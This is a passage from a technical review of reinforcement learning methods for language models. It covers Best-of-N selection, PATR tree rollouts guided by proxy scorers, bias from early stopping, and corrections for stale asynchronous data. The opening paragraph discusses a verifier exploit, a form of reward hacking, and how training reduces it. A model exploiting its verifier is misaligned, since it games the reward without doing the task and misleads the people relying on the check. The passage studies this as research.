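If the learner writes the answers, training can correct this error, because each mixed group makes the exploit less likely. Once the exploit's probability has fallen from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the best of 500 answers is correct 95 percent of the time, even if still only 10 percent of the model's answers are correct. If a separate policy writes the answers and never learns from the verifier, the exploit stays as common as before.

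Huang and colleagues also propose a pessimistic alternative that limits how much selection can raise the probability of any answer. On a set of grade-school math problems, Best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. The method gives zero weight to every answer that scores below a threshold. That is sensible for choosing a final answer, but if the method were used to gather data, good answers that the reward model scored below the threshold would never reach the verifier.

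### Guiding the search while a verifier supplies the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, come closest to using a proxy only for exploration. Their method, PATR, trains agents on tasks with many turns:

1. The agent starts four attempts at a task.
2. At fixed intervals, a scorer rates each unfinished attempt between 0 and 1.
3. Attempts with high scores split into two continuations. PATR stops those that score more than 0.5 below the median or repeat an action six times, and lets the rest continue.
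4. GRPO trains the agent on all attempts, using only the task's final reward. The stopped attempts serve as negative examples.

Li and colleagues tested PATR on FrozenLake, a grid navigation task, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering problems. The scorer used the distance to the goal on FrozenLake and a language model or learned step-level reward model on SWE-bench. PATR improved performance by up to 9.3 points on FrozenLake and 5.0 on SWE-bench. They report consistent gains over the other methods they tested, including one that branched at random, so the scores seem to have helped beyond branching itself.

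An agent's chance of success can depend heavily on the scorer that picks which start to continue. Suppose an agent makes a good start 10 percent of the time and finishes successfully from there 5 percent of the time, while other starts always fail. Sixteen independent attempts then have a 7.7 percent chance of at least one success. With about the same amount of compute, the agent could make 16 starts and continue one of them 16 times. The chance is then 46 percent if the scorer always picks a good start when there is one, 5.6 percent if it picks at random, and practically zero if it always picks a bad start when there is one.

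Li and colleagues acknowledge that branching introduces a "controlled and localized bias" but argue that the learning objective stays the same. For splitting, the bias is mild. Suppose a task allows two plans, A and B, with success rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a share $q$ of the group's attempts uses A. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average push toward A is proportional to

$$q(1-q)(r_A - r_B).$$

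The scorer changes $q$, the share of attempts that use one plan, which can slow learning but can't make the worse plan look better. When 90 percent of attempts use one plan, the average update toward the better plan is 36 percent as strong as with an even split. Designers could also restore the original proportions by giving each of two continuations half the weight.

Stopping attempts early is riskier. Suppose plan A succeeds 20 percent of the time and plan B 60 percent, but the scorer underrates B and stops 70 percent of its attempts regardless of how they would have ended. Stopped attempts are labeled "failed", so B appears to succeed only $0.3 \times 60 = 18$ percent of the time, and training favors A. The scorer therefore changes what is learned, even though it isn't part of the reward function. PATR's wide margin of 0.5 should make such mistakes less common. A safer rule would let a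 random, known fraction of the attempts marked for stopping finish, and give them more weight to represent the rest.

Other papers on tree methods don't test proxy guidance either. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses branching to make answers more diverse and takes the reward from a verifier. *TreeRL* (2025) uses step-level signals from the tree as training rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls search inside the training loop "a largely open research area".

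No published experiment appears to compare two uses of a deliberately flawed proxy in language model training, one where the proxy only guides sampling and the model trains on verified rewards, and one where the proxy is added to the reward. PATR's scorers were meant to agree with the task, and the learner generated every action itself. Its results are good evidence that a useful scorer can improve the data, but they don't show what happens when the scorer is systematically wrong.

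### Stale data in asynchronous training

Large training systems often write new answers while they update the model, so the answers come from a version that is several updates old. For each token $y_t$ after context $s_t$, they compute the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current model and $\mu$ the version that wrote the answer. A common training objective, which *COPC* (2026) gives in this form, averages

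$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

over tokens. Here $A_t$ is the advantage, and clipping moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from a successful answer stops affecting the model once its probability is 1.2 times what it was when the answer was written. A token from a failed answer stops once its probability is 0.8 times the original.

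With old data, a token's probability can reach this limit on change before an update begins. If the probability was 0.05 at sampling and has already risen to 0.065, the ratio is 1.3 and the model learns nothing more from a success. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) therefore uses the ratio from before the update, 1.3 in this example, as a weight and clips only the change during the update. *LlamaRL* (2025) sets only an upper limit on the ratio.

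These corrections apply to one token at a time, so they don't correct for how often the text before that token appears in the data. In a 1,000-token answer where each token has a ratio of 1.01, no token reaches the clipping limit, but the current model is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole answer as the model that generated it. Weighting by the product of all the ratios would correct this, but the variance would be enormous. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes compromises, such as clipping a length-normalized ratio for the whole answer or ignoring tokens with extreme weights.

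Even the token ratio can be hard to compute. The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that separating this difference from staleness requires the training software's probabilities at the old weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that those weights may no longer be available.

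All these methods are designed for old and current models that are similar. A separate policy that follows a proxy could remain very different from the learner, and clipping would then limit how far the learner could move away from it. In the two-turn example, suppose the learner starts as a copy of the proxy policy, which goes up 95 percent of the time at turn 2. Successes stop raising the probability of "down" when it reaches 6 percent. Failures keep lowering the probability of "up" until it reaches 76 percent, so the learner stops at about 24 percent "down", however many episodes the proxy policy generates. If the learner instead gathers new data itself each time it reaches the clipping limit, "down" reaches about 89 percent after six rounds.
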